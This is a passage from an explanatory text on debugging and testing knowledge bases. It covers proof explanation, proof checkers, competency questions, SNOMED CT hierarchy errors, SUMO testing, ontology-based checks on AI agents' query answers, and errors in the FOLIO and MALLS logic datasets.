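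XPLAIN stored medical facts separately from principles about what to do. One fact is that low potassium and extra digitalis both make it more likely that the wrong part of the heart will set its rhythm, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. Among the principles was a rule to reduce a drug's dose if the patient has a condition that increases the drug's dangers. XPLAIN searched the facts for conditions that fit this rule, found low potassium and high calcium, and created a check for each.

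Because XPLAIN kept a record of this work, it could explain its question about potassium by describing the danger to the heart. When the doctor then asked about calcium, it gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity. A doctor who disagreed could also tell whether the disagreement was about a medical fact or about what to do.

The record also has gaps. Where the advisor needed a number, XPLAIN prompted the developer for it, so the record apparently explains why the dose is reduced but not the size of the reduction. Swartout also found in informal trials that medical staff sometimes didn't understand the program's questions. One person wondered whether kidney function counts as "stable" if it is abnormal but not changing, a type of question XPLAIN did not address. And if a medical fact in the model is wrong, XPLAIN will produce both bad advice and a coherent explanation for it.

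### Finding a false rule by asking about its premises

Someone who only wants to know which rule is wrong can manage without medical reasons or a record of strategy. In *Knowledge-Level Debugging*, Poole and Mackworth give a procedure that requires only true-or-false answers about the subject. It works for rules with positive premises and a single positive conclusion, and treats a fact as a rule without premises. For a false conclusion, the steps are:

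1. Find the rule that the reasoner used to derive the conclusion.
2. Ask the person whether each premise of that rule is true.
3. If a premise is false, go back to step 1 with that premise as the conclusion.
4. If all the premises are true, report the rule. It leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so it must be false.

In the parental-leave example, an editor sees that the knowledge base entails Eligible(dee). This is false because Dee is an agency cleaner and only the employer's own staff can take leave. The reasoner reached this conclusion with Rule 1. Asked about the rule's premises, the editor answers that Dee is not an employee but that the other premises are true. The reasoner derived Employee(dee) from WorksIn(dee, finance) and the axiom that whoever works in a department is an employee. Dee does work in the finance department, so the axiom is false, and the procedure reports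 it.

The procedure can give the wrong result if the editor makes a mistake. Dee has cleaned the same offices for two years, so an editor might well say, incorrectly, that she is an employee. All the premises of Rule 1 then appear to be true, and the procedure reports Rule 1 as faulty even though it is correct.

A missing conclusion has no proof to take apart, so Poole and Mackworth use a different procedure:

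1. Look for a rule that has the missing statement as its conclusion and whose premises are all true.
2. If there is one, find a premise that the reasoner cannot prove, and repeat the procedure for that premise.
3. If there is none, report the statement, because the knowledge base lacks a rule or fact for it.

Suppose Fay is an apprentice who should be eligible, but the reasoner can't prove it. Rule 1 has the right conclusion, and all its premises are true of Fay. The reasoner can prove that she is an employee with over 12 months' service, but not that she works full-time. A payroll rule makes all apprentices full-time, but the reasoner can't prove that Fay is an apprentice. No rule or fact yields Apprentice(fay), because a clerk forgot to enter it, so the procedure reports it.

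Suppose Gil has worked for exactly 12 months, and the handbook grants leave after "at least 12 months". He should be eligible, but Over12Months(gil) is false, so no eligibility rule has premises that are all true of him. The procedure reports Eligible(gil), which points the editor to the right predicate, but the best correction is to change Rule 1 rather than add a rule for Gil.

An earlier edition of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* explains how to follow the procedure for false conclusions using a HOW command like MYCIN's. It also describes a "whynot" question that starts the procedure for missing conclusions. Poole and Mackworth reject ordinary execution traces for this purpose because a doctor or an electrician would have to learn how the reasoner works to read one.

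Ehud Shapiro had developed this approach for Prolog programs in the early 1980s, under the name algorithmic debugging. A person who works down from the conclusion of a long chain of inferences might have to answer hundreds of questions. Shapiro's "divide and query" method reduces that number by starting with a statement near the middle of the proof. If the statement is false, the error lies in the part that leads to it, and if it is true, the person can set that part aside. If each answer halves the remaining steps, a proof of 1,000 steps takes about ten questions.

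### Building a proof that people can read

These methods start from a proof, which most description logic reasoners don't supply. Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2025) note in *The Shape of EL Proofs* that, among reasoners that derive conclusions step by step, only ELK has supported proofs so far. Other tools start from a justification and add intermediate statements, and they can use any reasoner to test whether each statement follows.

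One way to find intermediate statements is to eliminate predicates one at a time, which logicians call forgetting. In the leave file, three rules lead from eligibility, through permanent posts and desks, to the evacuation list. Eliminating PermanentPost from the first two rules gives "everyone eligible has a desk". Eliminating HasDesk then gives "everyone eligible is on the evacuation list". *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* (2020) reports that proofs built this way are often better than ELK's on several measures of complexity.

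Even ELK's record needs editing before people see it. Alrabbaa and colleagues tested three sets of inference rules, including ELK's, on tasks from a 2015 competition between reasoners. They had to remove entries that only control the search, such as a note to start work on a class. They also removed some technical conditions because a reader would not see how they relate to the inference.

The choice of inference rules affects the shape of the proof. Suppose eight axioms form a chain, from "every A is a B" to "every H is an I". ELK's rule for linking subclasses requires one of the two statements to be an axiom from the file, so the proof adds one axiom at a time. A set of rules from a textbook can also link two derived statements, so it can join the axioms in pairs, then join the pairs, and so on. The measures that Alrabbaa and colleagues use give these values:

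| Measure | One axiom at a time | In pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Size: statements in the proof | 15 | 15 |
| Depth: steps on the longest branch | 7 | 3 |
| Cutwidth: most statements to keep in mind at once | 2 | 4 |

Which shape is better depends on the reader's purpose. The first version leaves less to remember when reading the whole proof from start to finish. In the second, someone looking for an error can follow a single suspicious branch in at most three steps. In the competition tasks, ELK's proofs were smaller and had simpler steps, while the textbook proofs were shallower.

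Finding the smallest proof is NP-complete if a statement that the proof uses several times counts only once, according to *Finding Small Proofs*. Which proof of a premise adds the fewest statements may then depend on what the rest of the proof has already established. If the proof is a tree, which repeats a statement and its proof wherever they are needed, a program can minimise each part separately, much as a route planner finds the shortest path. Depth is also easy to minimise this way, because it depends only on the deepest proof of a premise in the last step.

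Readers can shorten a proof further by leaving out what they already know. *Evonne* (2022) describes a proof viewer in which users can mark terms as known, hide parts of the proof and reveal it one step at a time. Leaving out steps is useful if the error is in the steps that remain. But suppose the fire officer wants to know why apprentices are on the evacuation list and marks all the personnel terms as known. The viewer could then state without proof that these apprentices have permanent posts, and the officer would never see the payroll rule that led to the surprising result.

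Answer set programs also need explanations of why something cannot be derived. In these programs, "not OnNotice(ana)" means that the program has no way to derive that Ana has handed in her notice. If a rule grants leave to staff who are not on notice, a tool explaining Ana's leave has to go through every rule that could put her on notice and show a condition that fails in each. The s(CASP) system prints proof trees that include these negative steps. Another tool, xclingo, lets the author choose which steps readers see by attaching English text to the relevant rules.

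Some conclusions depend on each other in a circle. If Ana works nights unless Bo does, and Bo works nights unless Ana does, the program has two acceptable answers. In the one where Ana works nights, she does so because Bo does not, and Bo does not because Ana does. An explanation has to break the circle by presenting one of these facts as an assumption.

### Comparing proof displays with people

Christian Alrabbaa and his colleagues ran four studies, with about 400 participants in total, on how to display description logic proofs. In *In the Head of the Beholder*, Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues compared proofs shown as trees with proofs written in English. They expected people with more experience of logic to do better with trees, and others to do better with text.

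The first study consisted of interviews with 16 students who had taken some logic. Each student read four medical proofs, one of which showed that amputating a finger is amputating a hand. The proofs were presented as trees or as text, and the short versions merged or left out easy steps. Students rated the short proofs easier in both formats. When they ranked all four versions from 1 (very easy) to 4 (very difficult), the median was 1.5 for the short tree, 2 for both the short text and the long tree, and 3.5 for the long text. Experience with logic made no measurable difference, though 16 students are too few to rule one out.

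When the subject was familiar, some students in this study spotted the wrong axiom immediately, without looking at the proof. That ability helps editors who know their field, but it meant that the study was not testing the proofs alone. The researchers therefore switched to invented words, as in "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes", or to letters.

In the second study, 101 people recruited online took a 16-question test of general reasoning, then decided which statements follow from a set of axioms and which could fill a blank in a proof. They averaged 16 out of 24 on the logic tasks, and their reasoning test scores explained 30% of the variation in their logic scores. The researchers therefore used the reasoning test in the third study, instead of people's own estimates of their experience, to look for groups that benefit from different displays. That study also compared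 static proofs with interactive ones.

None of the studies produced evidence for the main hypothesis. Most people preferred short trees when they compared displays directly, but this preference made no difference to how well they understood the proofs. Researchers who ask only which display people like could easily miss this.

Preferences vary among specialists too. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) describes interviews with 10 people who often work with description logics. In one comparison, six found a proof by elimination easier than a more detailed proof, three saw no difference, and one preferred the detailed proof. The researchers took this as a reason to offer several types of proof.

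*Explorable Proofs* (2026) measures understanding in greater detail, though with mathematical proofs. Its 16 participants used an interactive proof for one task and a written proof with a chatbot for another. They answered questions about which steps depend on which and whether each premise is necessary. They also put scrambled steps in order, with three or four mixed in that didn't belong. These questions are closer to an editor's work than ranking displays is, since an editor also has to know what would happen without a given axiom. But all but one of the participants were familiar or very familiar with proofs of this complexity, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

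### Checking a proof with an independent program

Displaying a derivation clearly doesn't help if the reasoner made a mistake. Fast reasoners are large programs that use many shortcuts, and an error in any of them could produce a conclusion that the axioms don't entail. Developers can avoid verifying the whole program by making it output a proof in a fixed format, often called a certificate. A much smaller program, the checker, then accepts each line of the proof only if it is an axiom from the file or follows from earlier lines by one of a short list of inference rules.

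The checker can be small because it doesn't have to search for anything. It also doesn't matter how the proof was found, and it could even come from a language model. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) asked models to list the essential axioms and write out each step in a set format, which would suit this type of checking. Its tests included cases where the axioms may not be sufficient to prove the conclusion.

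SAT solvers routinely produce certificates. These programs search for values of the variables that make a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" true. If a solver finds such values, it can print them. If it reports that there are none, a proof is the only practical evidence. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to settle a problem about colouring whole numbers. A program could check the resulting 200-terabyte proof, but it was too long for anyone to read.

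A certificate and an explanation therefore have different requirements, but a certificate can be turned into an explanation. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (2025) describes a program that does this for puzzles such as Sudoku. Steps in the certificate may rely on constraints that the solver added, and may conclude only that one of several things is true. In the explanation, each step relies on the user's constraints or on earlier steps, and concludes something definite, such as that a cell contains a 4. The program chooses steps that need only a few of the user's constraints where possible.

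The checker itself can contain errors. Its developers can reduce the risk by keeping it short, by having different people write a second one, or by proving it correct in a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Johannes Tantow, Markus Krötzsch and their colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove a checker correct for Datalog, a simple rule language. Users then have to trust the core of Lean instead, which many more people have examined, and they also have to trust that the definition of "correct" is the right one. The work takes specialists, and even they find proof assistants hard to use effectively, according to *QED in Context*, a study by Shi, Torczon and colleagues of 30 people at their everyday work.

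The checker must also read the same axioms that the editor approved. Many reasoners first rewrite the axioms in a simpler form, sometimes giving new names to parts of long axioms. A checker that starts from the rewritten version will miss any change the rewriting made to an axiom's meaning.

Even a correct checker can mislead people if the program that displays its results is faulty. Freek Wiedijk studied this problem in proof assistants and called it Pollack-inconsistency, after Randy Pollack, who had written about what it takes to believe a machine-checked proof. Wiedijk's test is to print a formula and have the system read it back in. If the result is not the original formula, a user may believe that the system has proved something it has not. Suppose a knowledge base contains ¬(Employee(gil) ∧ FullTime(gil)), and the display drops the brackets:

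¬Employee(gil) ∧ FullTime(gil)

The original is true if Gil is a part-time employee. The printed version means that he is a full-time worker who is not an employee. Wiedijk found that many proof assistants failed his test, and showed that a small change to the printing code would fix the problem. A display that replaces identifiers with English labels has a similar weakness if two predicates share a label, because a reader can't tell the predicates apart.

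Finally, no checker tests whether the axioms are true. Here is the complete proof that Dee is eligible for parental leave:

1. WorksIn(dee, finance) (axiom)
2. ∀x∀y(WorksIn(x, y) → Employee(x)) (axiom)
3. Employee(dee) (from 1 and 2)
4. FullTime(dee) (axiom)
5. Over12Months(dee) (axiom)
6. ∀x(Employee(x) ∧ FullTime(x) ∧ Over12Months(x) → Eligible(x)) (axiom)
7. Eligible(dee) (from 3, 4, 5 and 6)

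The checker finds lines 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 in the file. For line 3, it puts *dee* and *finance* in place of x and y in line 2 and confirms that line 1 matches the part before the arrow. It checks line 7 the same way and accepts the proof, as any correct checker would. The conclusion is still wrong because line 2 is false. Dee works for an agency and has no right to the leave.

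## Testing a knowledge base against questions, cases and data

Without looking at the proof, a tester can catch the false conclusion that Dee, the agency cleaner, is eligible for parental leave. Before running the reasoner, the tester writes down that Eligible(dee) should not follow. The reasoner derives it, so the test fails and someone looks for the false axiom.

People who build knowledge bases use several kinds of test:

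| Test | What it needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | The axioms | Axioms that cannot all be true |
| Satisfiability check | The axioms and a class | A class that can have no members |
| Competency question | A question and its known answer | A missing or unwanted conclusion |
| Example world | The axioms and a person who knows the subject | A situation that the axioms wrongly allow |
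| Pitfall scan | The axioms and their labels | Patterns that often accompany mistakes |
| Data constraint | The recorded facts and a rule about their form | Missing or malformed entries |

The first two need only the knowledge base, so a program can repeat them after every edit. But they cannot detect when a rule differs from the staff handbook.

### Contradictions and impossible classes

A knowledge base can be consistent and still contain a class that can never have members. Suppose an encoder adds ∀x(StaffContractor(x) → Employee(x) ∧ Contractor(x)) to the leave file. Rule 2 prevents anyone from being a staff contractor, so the axioms can all be true only if there are none. The first clerk to enter a staff contractor will make the file inconsistent. A satisfiability check finds the problem before that happens.

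Both checks depend on negative axioms like Rule 2. Wei and Bodenreider (2010), in *Using the Abstraction Network in Complement to Description Logics for Quality Assurance*, give the example of a class placed under both "Procedure" and "Body structure". Nothing can be both, but SNOMED CT's language could not express this, so its reasoner would have accepted the class.

Wei and Bodenreider examined two errors that human reviewers had found in SNOMED CT and worked out why the reasoner had missed them. A program had grouped concepts that use the same relationships so the reviewers could compare a few similar ones at a time.

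In the first case, "Specimen obtained by amputation" should have been a kind of "Surgical excision sample", but SNOMED CT listed the two side by side. It also listed the procedures amputation and excision side by side, although amputation is a kind of excision. Because the same link was missing in both places, nothing conflicted. When Wei and Bodenreider made amputation a kind of excision in their own copy, the reasoner corrected the specimens without further edits.

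The second case was a duplicate. "Leukocyte" is another name for a white blood cell, but "Leukocyte specimen" appeared as a subclass of "White blood cell sample". The reasoner could not infer that the two classes were equivalent because the definition of "Leukocyte specimen" gave only necessary conditions ("if" rather than "if and only if"). It could do so once the definition also gave sufficient conditions.

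Wei and Bodenreider also checked that their corrections had not introduced an inconsistency, although an ontology without negation cannot have one.

Other reviewers found faults throughout the hierarchy. Alan Rector, Sebastian Brandt and Thomas Schneider reported in 2011 that some links put parts of the foot in the pelvis. Héja, Surján and Varga (2008), in *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT*, compared its concepts with DOLCE, a general ontology that separates, for example, objects from processes. They found haemin, a constituent of haemoglobin, classified as a kind of haemoglobin, and alcoholic drinks classified as a kind of ethyl alcohol. They chose concepts because they are easy to get wrong, so their examples don't indicate an error rate. They also accept that such errors matter little to a clinician who is only looking for a term.

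### How missing links change a search for patients

The errors matter more to a researcher who searches health records, because a search for a disease returns patients with that diagnosis or any diagnosis below it in the hierarchy. A missing subclass link leaves patients out, and a wrong one adds patients who don't belong.

Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, measured this in the records of about 7 million Americans. They used 407 missing links and 48 wrong ones, all of which medical or terminology experts had confirmed. For each link, they compared the patients that a search finds now with those it would find after the correction:

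| Search term | Error in SNOMED CT | Patients found now | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis of knee | Leaves out osteoarthritis of knee | 47,552 | 660,907 |
| Arthritis of spine | Leaves out spondylosis | 197,609 | 945,118 |
| Traumatic blister | Leaves out infected blisters of the trunk | 29,808 | 29,885 |
| Disturbance in content of thought | Includes every finding about thought content | 212,681 | 8 |

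A knee arthritis study that relied on this hierarchy would miss 93% of its patients, and most of those it found would have the less common forms of the disease. The blister error has almost no effect. These four examples, from the twenty that Hao and colleagues print, show how large the effect can be, but not its usual size. The records contained no relevant patients for 16 of the 48 wrong links.

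The study also reports that missing links significantly reduce recall, the share of the right patients that a search finds. This result was almost inevitable, because adding a link can only add patients. The averages can be misleading because they include searches for every broader term. For the knee error, average recall is 97% when patients are pooled across these searches, but the search for knee arthritis itself finds only 7% of the right patients.

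Hao and colleagues corrected one link at a time, which can distort the counts when errors are connected. In SNOMED CT, the link between toxic encephalopathy and toxic metabolic encephalopathy pointed the wrong way. Correcting it raises the count for toxic encephalopathy from 67,908 patients to 192,904. The new count is probably too high, because nearly 125,000 of those patients have a diagnosis of metabolic encephalopathy, which another wrong link had placed under toxic metabolic encephalopathy.

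The confirmed links are probably not the only ones missing. In an earlier study, a program suggested 3,228 missing links, and an expert confirmed 89 of a random sample of 100. However, SNOMED CT's editors had already repaired 368 of the 812 missing links Hao's team had collected from its previous work.

### Questions with known answers

It is easy to write a test for the knee error that checks whether the knowledge base classifies osteoarthritis of the knee as a kind of arthritis of the knee. This test is a competency question, a question with a known answer that a knowledge base must answer correctly. Michael Grüninger and Mark Fox proposed competency questions in 1995 as a way to specify what an ontology must be able to do.

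For Rule 1 of the leave file, a tester could invent four people. One is a full-time employee with over 12 months' service, and each of the others fails a different one of those three conditions. Eligibility should follow only for the first person. The faulty version that joins everything with "and" passes the first test and fails the other three.

Testers should take the expected answers from the handbook rather than the axioms. Gil has exactly 12 months' service, so a tester who reads the handbook will expect him to be eligible, and the test will expose the mistake in Rule 1. If the tester reads only Rule 1, they will expect him to be ineligible, and the test will pass without revealing the mistake.

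Writing down an expected answer also forces the tester to choose between "no" and "unknown". If the tester writes one test for every kind of worker, one of those tests will cover Bo, with the expected answer "not eligible". The reasoner cannot derive this answer, so the employer learns that a rule is missing.

C. Maria Keet and Agnieszka Ławrynowicz adapted test-driven development, a method from programming, to ontologies. The author writes each test before the axiom it is meant to check:

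1. Write a statement that should follow from the finished ontology.
2. Run the test and confirm that it fails, because the statement doesn't follow yet.
3. Add the axiom.
4. Run the test again, together with all the earlier ones.

The second step catches tests that would have passed without the edit. The last step catches edits that break something elsewhere, such as a payroll rule that changes the evacuation list.

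### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

Suppose paragraph 9 of the handbook requires employees on fixed-term contracts to get their manager's approval before taking leave. The encoder uses the existing predicate Contractor for people on fixed-term contracts:

∀x(Employee(x) ∧ Contractor(x) → NeedsApproval(x))

The tester asks the reasoner whether every employee on a fixed-term contract needs approval, and the answer is yes. But under Rule 2 nobody is both an employee and a contractor, so the condition is never met and the statement is vacuously true, meaning it is true whatever follows the arrow. The reasoner would also return yes for the claim that no such employee needs approval. If the encoder had run the test before adding the rule, the test would already have passed, which is a sign that something is wrong. Asking the reasoner whether anyone can be both an employee and a contractor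 would reveal the cause.

An inconsistent knowledge base entails everything, so it passes every test for an expected conclusion. For example, the test for Ana's eligibility would still have passed after the clerk entered Bo as both an employee and a contractor. An empty file passes almost any test for something that should not follow, because almost nothing follows from it. A useful set of tests therefore needs both kinds of test, and the tester should check consistency first.

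A test that checks that an unwanted conclusion does not follow can pass for trivial reasons. If the tester misspells a predicate and asks for Elligible(dee), the reasoner will not derive it, even if Eligible(dee) follows from the knowledge base. If the reasoner runs out of time, the tester may take its failure to find a proof as evidence that none exists.

Some tools guard against vacuous passes. *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of logic problems whose answers come from a solver. If no situation satisfies the rules, the software returns "false" when checking whether a statement must be true, so a contradictory set of rules cannot pass such a test.

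### Thousands of questions about SUMO

Writing competency questions by hand is slow, and a tester can easily write many that test the same few axioms. Javier Álvez and his colleagues instead generated questions to test SUMO, a general ontology of things like plans, machines and processes. They took the questions from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms and records how the groups are related. An existing mapping connects WordNet's groups to SUMO's concepts.

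Álvez, Lucio and Rigau (2017), in *Black-box Testing of First-Order Logic Ontologies Using WordNet*, give an example based on the word "schedule". In WordNet, the noun names the result of what the verb describes. The mapping places the verb under SUMO's Planning and the noun under its Plan. A program therefore generates the statement that some plan is the result of some planning:

∃x∃y(Planning(x) ∧ Plan(y) ∧ Result(x, y))

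An automated prover then tries to prove both the statement and its negation. SUMO passes if the prover proves the statement and fails if it proves the negation. If the prover proves neither within its time and memory limits, the question is unresolved. Trying both can also help detect an inconsistent ontology, since both would follow from it. The team could also measure coverage by recording which axioms appear in the proofs.

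The method later produced 16,972 questions. Álvez, Gonzalez-Dios and Rigau (2019), in *Commonsense Reasoning Using WordNet and SUMO*, checked a random 1% of them by hand, including the proofs and the mapping:

| Result | Questions | Questions with a wrong mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 65 | 14 |
| Failed | 17 | 8 |
| Unresolved | 87 | 36 |
| Total | 169 | 58 |

In 14 of the 65 passes, SUMO gave the expected answer to a question that did not have its intended meaning. The adjective "homemade", for instance, was mapped to the process of making something. Álvez and colleagues warn that an expected result does not always show that the ontology models its subject correctly.

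None of the 17 failures exposed a false axiom, because every axiom used in the 82 proofs agreed with what the researchers knew about the world. Eight failures involved a wrong mapping, and in the other nine WordNet and SUMO conflicted. For example, WordNet classifies a cloud as a physical phenomenon, while SUMO implies that no cloud is a natural process. When the two sources conflict, someone has to decide which one to change.

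Of the 51 unresolved questions with a correct mapping, 45 had no answer in SUMO because the necessary knowledge was missing. The other six had answers, but the provers could not find them in time. A prover's output does not distinguish these two cases, so the researchers had to tell them apart by hand.

The tests have nonetheless helped to improve the ontology. In *Improving the Competency of First-Order Ontologies*, Álvez, Lucio and Rigau (2015) used feedback from the provers to revise their version of SUMO. A prover could then derive "Humans can reason", which did not follow from the previous version.

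### Looking at the situations that the axioms allow

Testers think of questions about problems they already suspect. A program can instead generate situations in which all the axioms are true and show them to someone who knows the subject. If that person rejects a situation, the axioms are missing a restriction. The Alloy tool works this way, and Amazon's tool generates tests from a customer's policy.

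*HyperLogic* uses this idea to check translations of long Chinese puzzles into logic. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each translated every puzzle independently, and a solver computed the answers. Programs and AI agents then looked for faults in the translations, and a human logic expert made the final decisions. Zhang and colleagues describe three checks, which the leave file can illustrate.

First, the encoder links every sentence of the source text to the formulas that represent it, or explains why it needs none. A program reports any text without a link. Suppose the encoder links the handbook sentence "Contractors cannot take parental leave" to Rule 2, believing that the rule excludes contractors. The program reports nothing because the link exists, and it can't check whether the formula and the sentence have the same meaning.

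The second check can catch this mistake. A program generates situations that the formulas allow, describes them in the words of the text, and gives them to a separate checker, who looks for any sentence in the text that they violate. In one situation, Bo, a contractor, is on parental leave, which the handbook forbids. Judging one situation is easier than judging a whole set of rules, and the checker doesn't have to think of the counterexample, which people in the capture-the-flag experiment often failed to do. But the program shows only a sample of the possible situations, so it may never show the one with Bo.

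The third check looks for restrictions that the text doesn't support. The sample never includes situations that the formulas wrongly exclude, so the program removes one formula at a time and shows the situations that become possible. Suppose the encoder has added "every manager works full-time". Without that formula, the program can produce a part-time manager. Nothing in the handbook rules this out, so the formula is unsupported.

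Removing formulas one at a time can miss restrictions that overlap. If the encoder had also written that every manager works 40 hours and that everyone who works 40 hours is full-time, deleting the original formula would change nothing, because the other two still exclude part-time managers. So when removing a formula allows no new situations, Zhang and colleagues don't judge the formula on that basis.

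The results suggest that comparing two independent translations is a poor substitute for such an audit. When the two translations gave the same answer, both still needed correction in 27% of cases, and the source text was ambiguous in another 14%. The two models had often misread the text in the same way. When the answers differed, one translation needed correction in 81% of cases and both in 5%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that misreadings may remain even after the expert's review.

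### Pitfall scanners and data constraints

A pitfall scanner needs neither expected answers nor a source text. The best-known one, OOPS!, by María Poveda-Villalón and her colleagues, searches an ontology for about 40 patterns that often accompany mistakes, such as classes without disjointness axioms, relations without a domain or range, loops in the hierarchy and missing labels. It could warn the employer that nothing in the file makes part-time and full-time staff disjoint, which is why the reasoner accepted Cal as both. The employer would still need to check whether the warning points to a mistake, since many classes do overlap. A scanner cannot detect that "over 12 months" should be "at least 12 months".

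Data constraints check the recorded facts. SHACL, a language that the World Wide Web Consortium standardised in 2017, lets an author specify what form entries must take. Suppose every employee must have a start date, and a clerk leaves Ana's blank. If the requirement is written as a SHACL constraint, the program reports the missing date. An OWL reasoner given the same requirement as an axiom would instead infer that Ana has a start date, even though none is recorded.

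OWL and SHACL also differ in how they treat a file that lists more values than a rule allows. If each employee can have only one manager and the file lists Ivo and Jan as Cal's managers, an OWL reasoner infers that Ivo and Jan are the same person, unless an axiom states that they are different. A SHACL program reports that Cal has too many managers.

A SHACL constraint could also have caught the mistake about Dee. If it requires everyone who works in a department to be recorded as an employee, the program reports that Dee is not. But if someone first runs the reasoner and adds its conclusions to the data, they include Employee(dee), derived from the false axiom, and the program no longer reports a violation. The same happens if the clerk enters Employee(dee) by hand. Like any other test, a SHACL constraint can also pass without checking anything. If the author misspells the class it applies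 to, the program finds no members to check and reports no violations.

### Ontologies as checks on an AI agent's answers

Developers also use ontologies to check the work of AI agents that answer questions from large databases. The agent translates a question into a database query, and a program compares the query and its results with the ontology. Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, illustrate the possible outcomes with invented questions about Dublin:

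- Asked when Dublin was founded, the agent looks up its birth date. In the ontology only people have birth dates and no city is a person, so the program rightly flags the answer.
- Asked for Dublin's population, the agent writes a correct query. The ontology's authors forgot to declare "population", so the program raises a false alarm.
- Asked who founded Dublin, the agent lists people born there. Everyone on the list is a person and Dublin is a place, so the program finds nothing wrong.

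The main test used UniProt, a database of proteins. Seven language models answered 210 questions with known answers, three times each. The researchers compared the ontology that UniProt's own experts publish with one derived automatically from patterns in the data, and with several that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote from a summary of the data. For some of these, they replaced the names in the summary with meaningless ones so that Claude could not simply recall the published ontology.

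| Basis of the check | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| Derived from the data | 8.2% | 3.5% |
| Written by a model, names hidden | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| Written by a model, names visible (three versions) | 6.7%, 8.6% and 43.4% | 3.2%, 6.6% and 24.3% |
| No ontology, flags only empty results | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Language model as judge | 40.3% | 16.2% |

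Using the experts' ontology to flag answers was hardly better than flagging them at random. Of the answers it flagged, 17% were wrong, compared with 15.5% of all the answers checked. Most of the audited false alarms came from terms that the ontology doesn't declare. Most of the rest came from reading its axioms as constraints, so that a missing entry counted as a violation. In a few places the ontology contradicts its own data. For example, it declares one property to be a decimal number, but all 139 recorded values are whole numbers. These results don't make it a bad ontology for its original purpose, which was to describe proteins, not to check queries.

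The ontology derived from the data raised fewer false alarms partly because the researchers built it to accept any pattern that occurs at least five times. That is reasonable for checking queries, but it would be a serious weakness in checking the data themselves. If clerks had entered five agency cleaners as employees, an ontology derived from the leave file would accept the error.

The researchers also planted errors in correct queries. Some changed a query's meaning but not its form, for example so that it returned the largest value instead of the smallest. The experts' ontology, the ontology derived from the data and the ontologies written with hidden names caught none of the 245 errors of this kind. The altered queries would correctly answer other questions, and an ontology contains no record of what the user asked.

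A language model was given 41 of these errors, with the question as well as the answer, and caught them all. It also flagged far more wrong answers among the agents' real ones than the experts' ontology did. But when the agents tried again after its objections, they corrected 40 wrong answers and changed 83 correct ones to wrong ones, compared with 28 and 5 after objections based on the experts' ontology.

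## Checking formulas written by language models

A language model can translate a staff handbook into logic in minutes. Systems that work this way usually have the model write the formulas and a reasoner derive answers from them. The reasoner's inferences are sound, but its answers can still be wrong if the model's formulas are wrong.

*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) separates model output that the solver cannot run from output that runs but has the wrong meaning. A missing bracket stops the solver, so someone notices it, but a wrong meaning is harder to notice. If the model turns the handbook's "at least 12 months" into "more than 12", most answers are still right, and only questions about someone like Gil, who has exactly 12 months' service, get a wrong answer.

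### Errors in the reference formulas

Researchers usually measure how well a model translates English into logic by comparing its formulas with reference formulas in a dataset. Two widely used datasets are FOLIO and MALLS. FOLIO contains short stories and conclusions, each in English and in logic. People did at least part of the curation. GPT-4 generated MALLS, and the dataset's creators described the 1,000 items in its test set as human-checked.

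In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) audited one part of each dataset. Two reviewers who had studied logic each reviewed half of the items and then checked the other's half.

| | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed | 275 | 100 |
| Wrong formula | 117 (42.5%) | 42 (42%) |
| Of these, well-formed but with the wrong meaning | 88 | 39 |
| Ambiguous English sentence | 49 (17.8%) | 51 (51%) |
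| Reviewers disagreed about the formula | 9.1% | 7% |
| Reviewers disagreed about ambiguity | 10.2% | 13% |

One MALLS sentence states that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities. Its formula had the arrow backwards, so that every relaxing vacation had to include both. The reviewers also made mistakes. The correction note for one FOLIO story mentions removing brackets that "the previous reviewer" had wrongly added. The reviewers settled disagreements by discussion, and Brunello and colleagues expect some mistakes to remain. As a control, the audit also covered 213 formulas from student exercises that instructors had already validated with an automatic tool. The reviewers found no wrong formulas there, so the errors they found elsewhere were probably not just the result of overly strict reviewing.

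The two error rates are not directly comparable because some FOLIO items contain several sentences. FOLIO's 275 items are 202 single-sentence conclusions and 73 stories of about six sentences each, and a story counts as wrong if any of its sentences has a wrong formula. If each wrong item contains only one such sentence, about 18% of FOLIO's sentences have wrong formulas. The share is higher if some stories contain several. Each MALLS item is a single sentence, so 42% of its audited sentences had wrong formulas. All of them had supposedly passed a human check, so the audit is evidence about how well people check formulas as well as how well models write them.

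FOLIO also labels each conclusion as true, false or unknown, given its story. Brunello and colleagues corrected 17 of these labels, which they give as 8.4% of the dataset. The 17 are 8.4% of the 202 conclusions, which are the only items with labels, but 6.2% of all 275 items.

Ambiguity causes a separate problem because a dataset has only one reference formula for each sentence. "An organisation is non-profit if it has a charitable mission" may state a sufficient condition or a definition, and a formula that doesn't match the reference reading is scored as wrong. The reviewers set a convention for each common ambiguity and marked the affected items so other researchers can exclude them.

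Brunello and colleagues then tested three models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-4o-mini, on the original data and the corrected data. None of them was among the leading models of 2026. Accuracy was 11 to 23 percentage points higher on the corrected data. Gemma, the strongest of the three, rose from 50.9% to 74.2% on FOLIO and from 66% to 86% on MALLS. Fairer marking may not explain the whole rise, because the models also received a corrected list of predicates to use.

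Datasets for temporal logic have similar faults. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) removed 48.43% of the data in the benchmarks it used after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies.

### Reviewing only what a model flags

Few projects can afford two trained reviewers for every formula. Brunello and colleagues tested a cheaper procedure, in which a model decides what people look at first:

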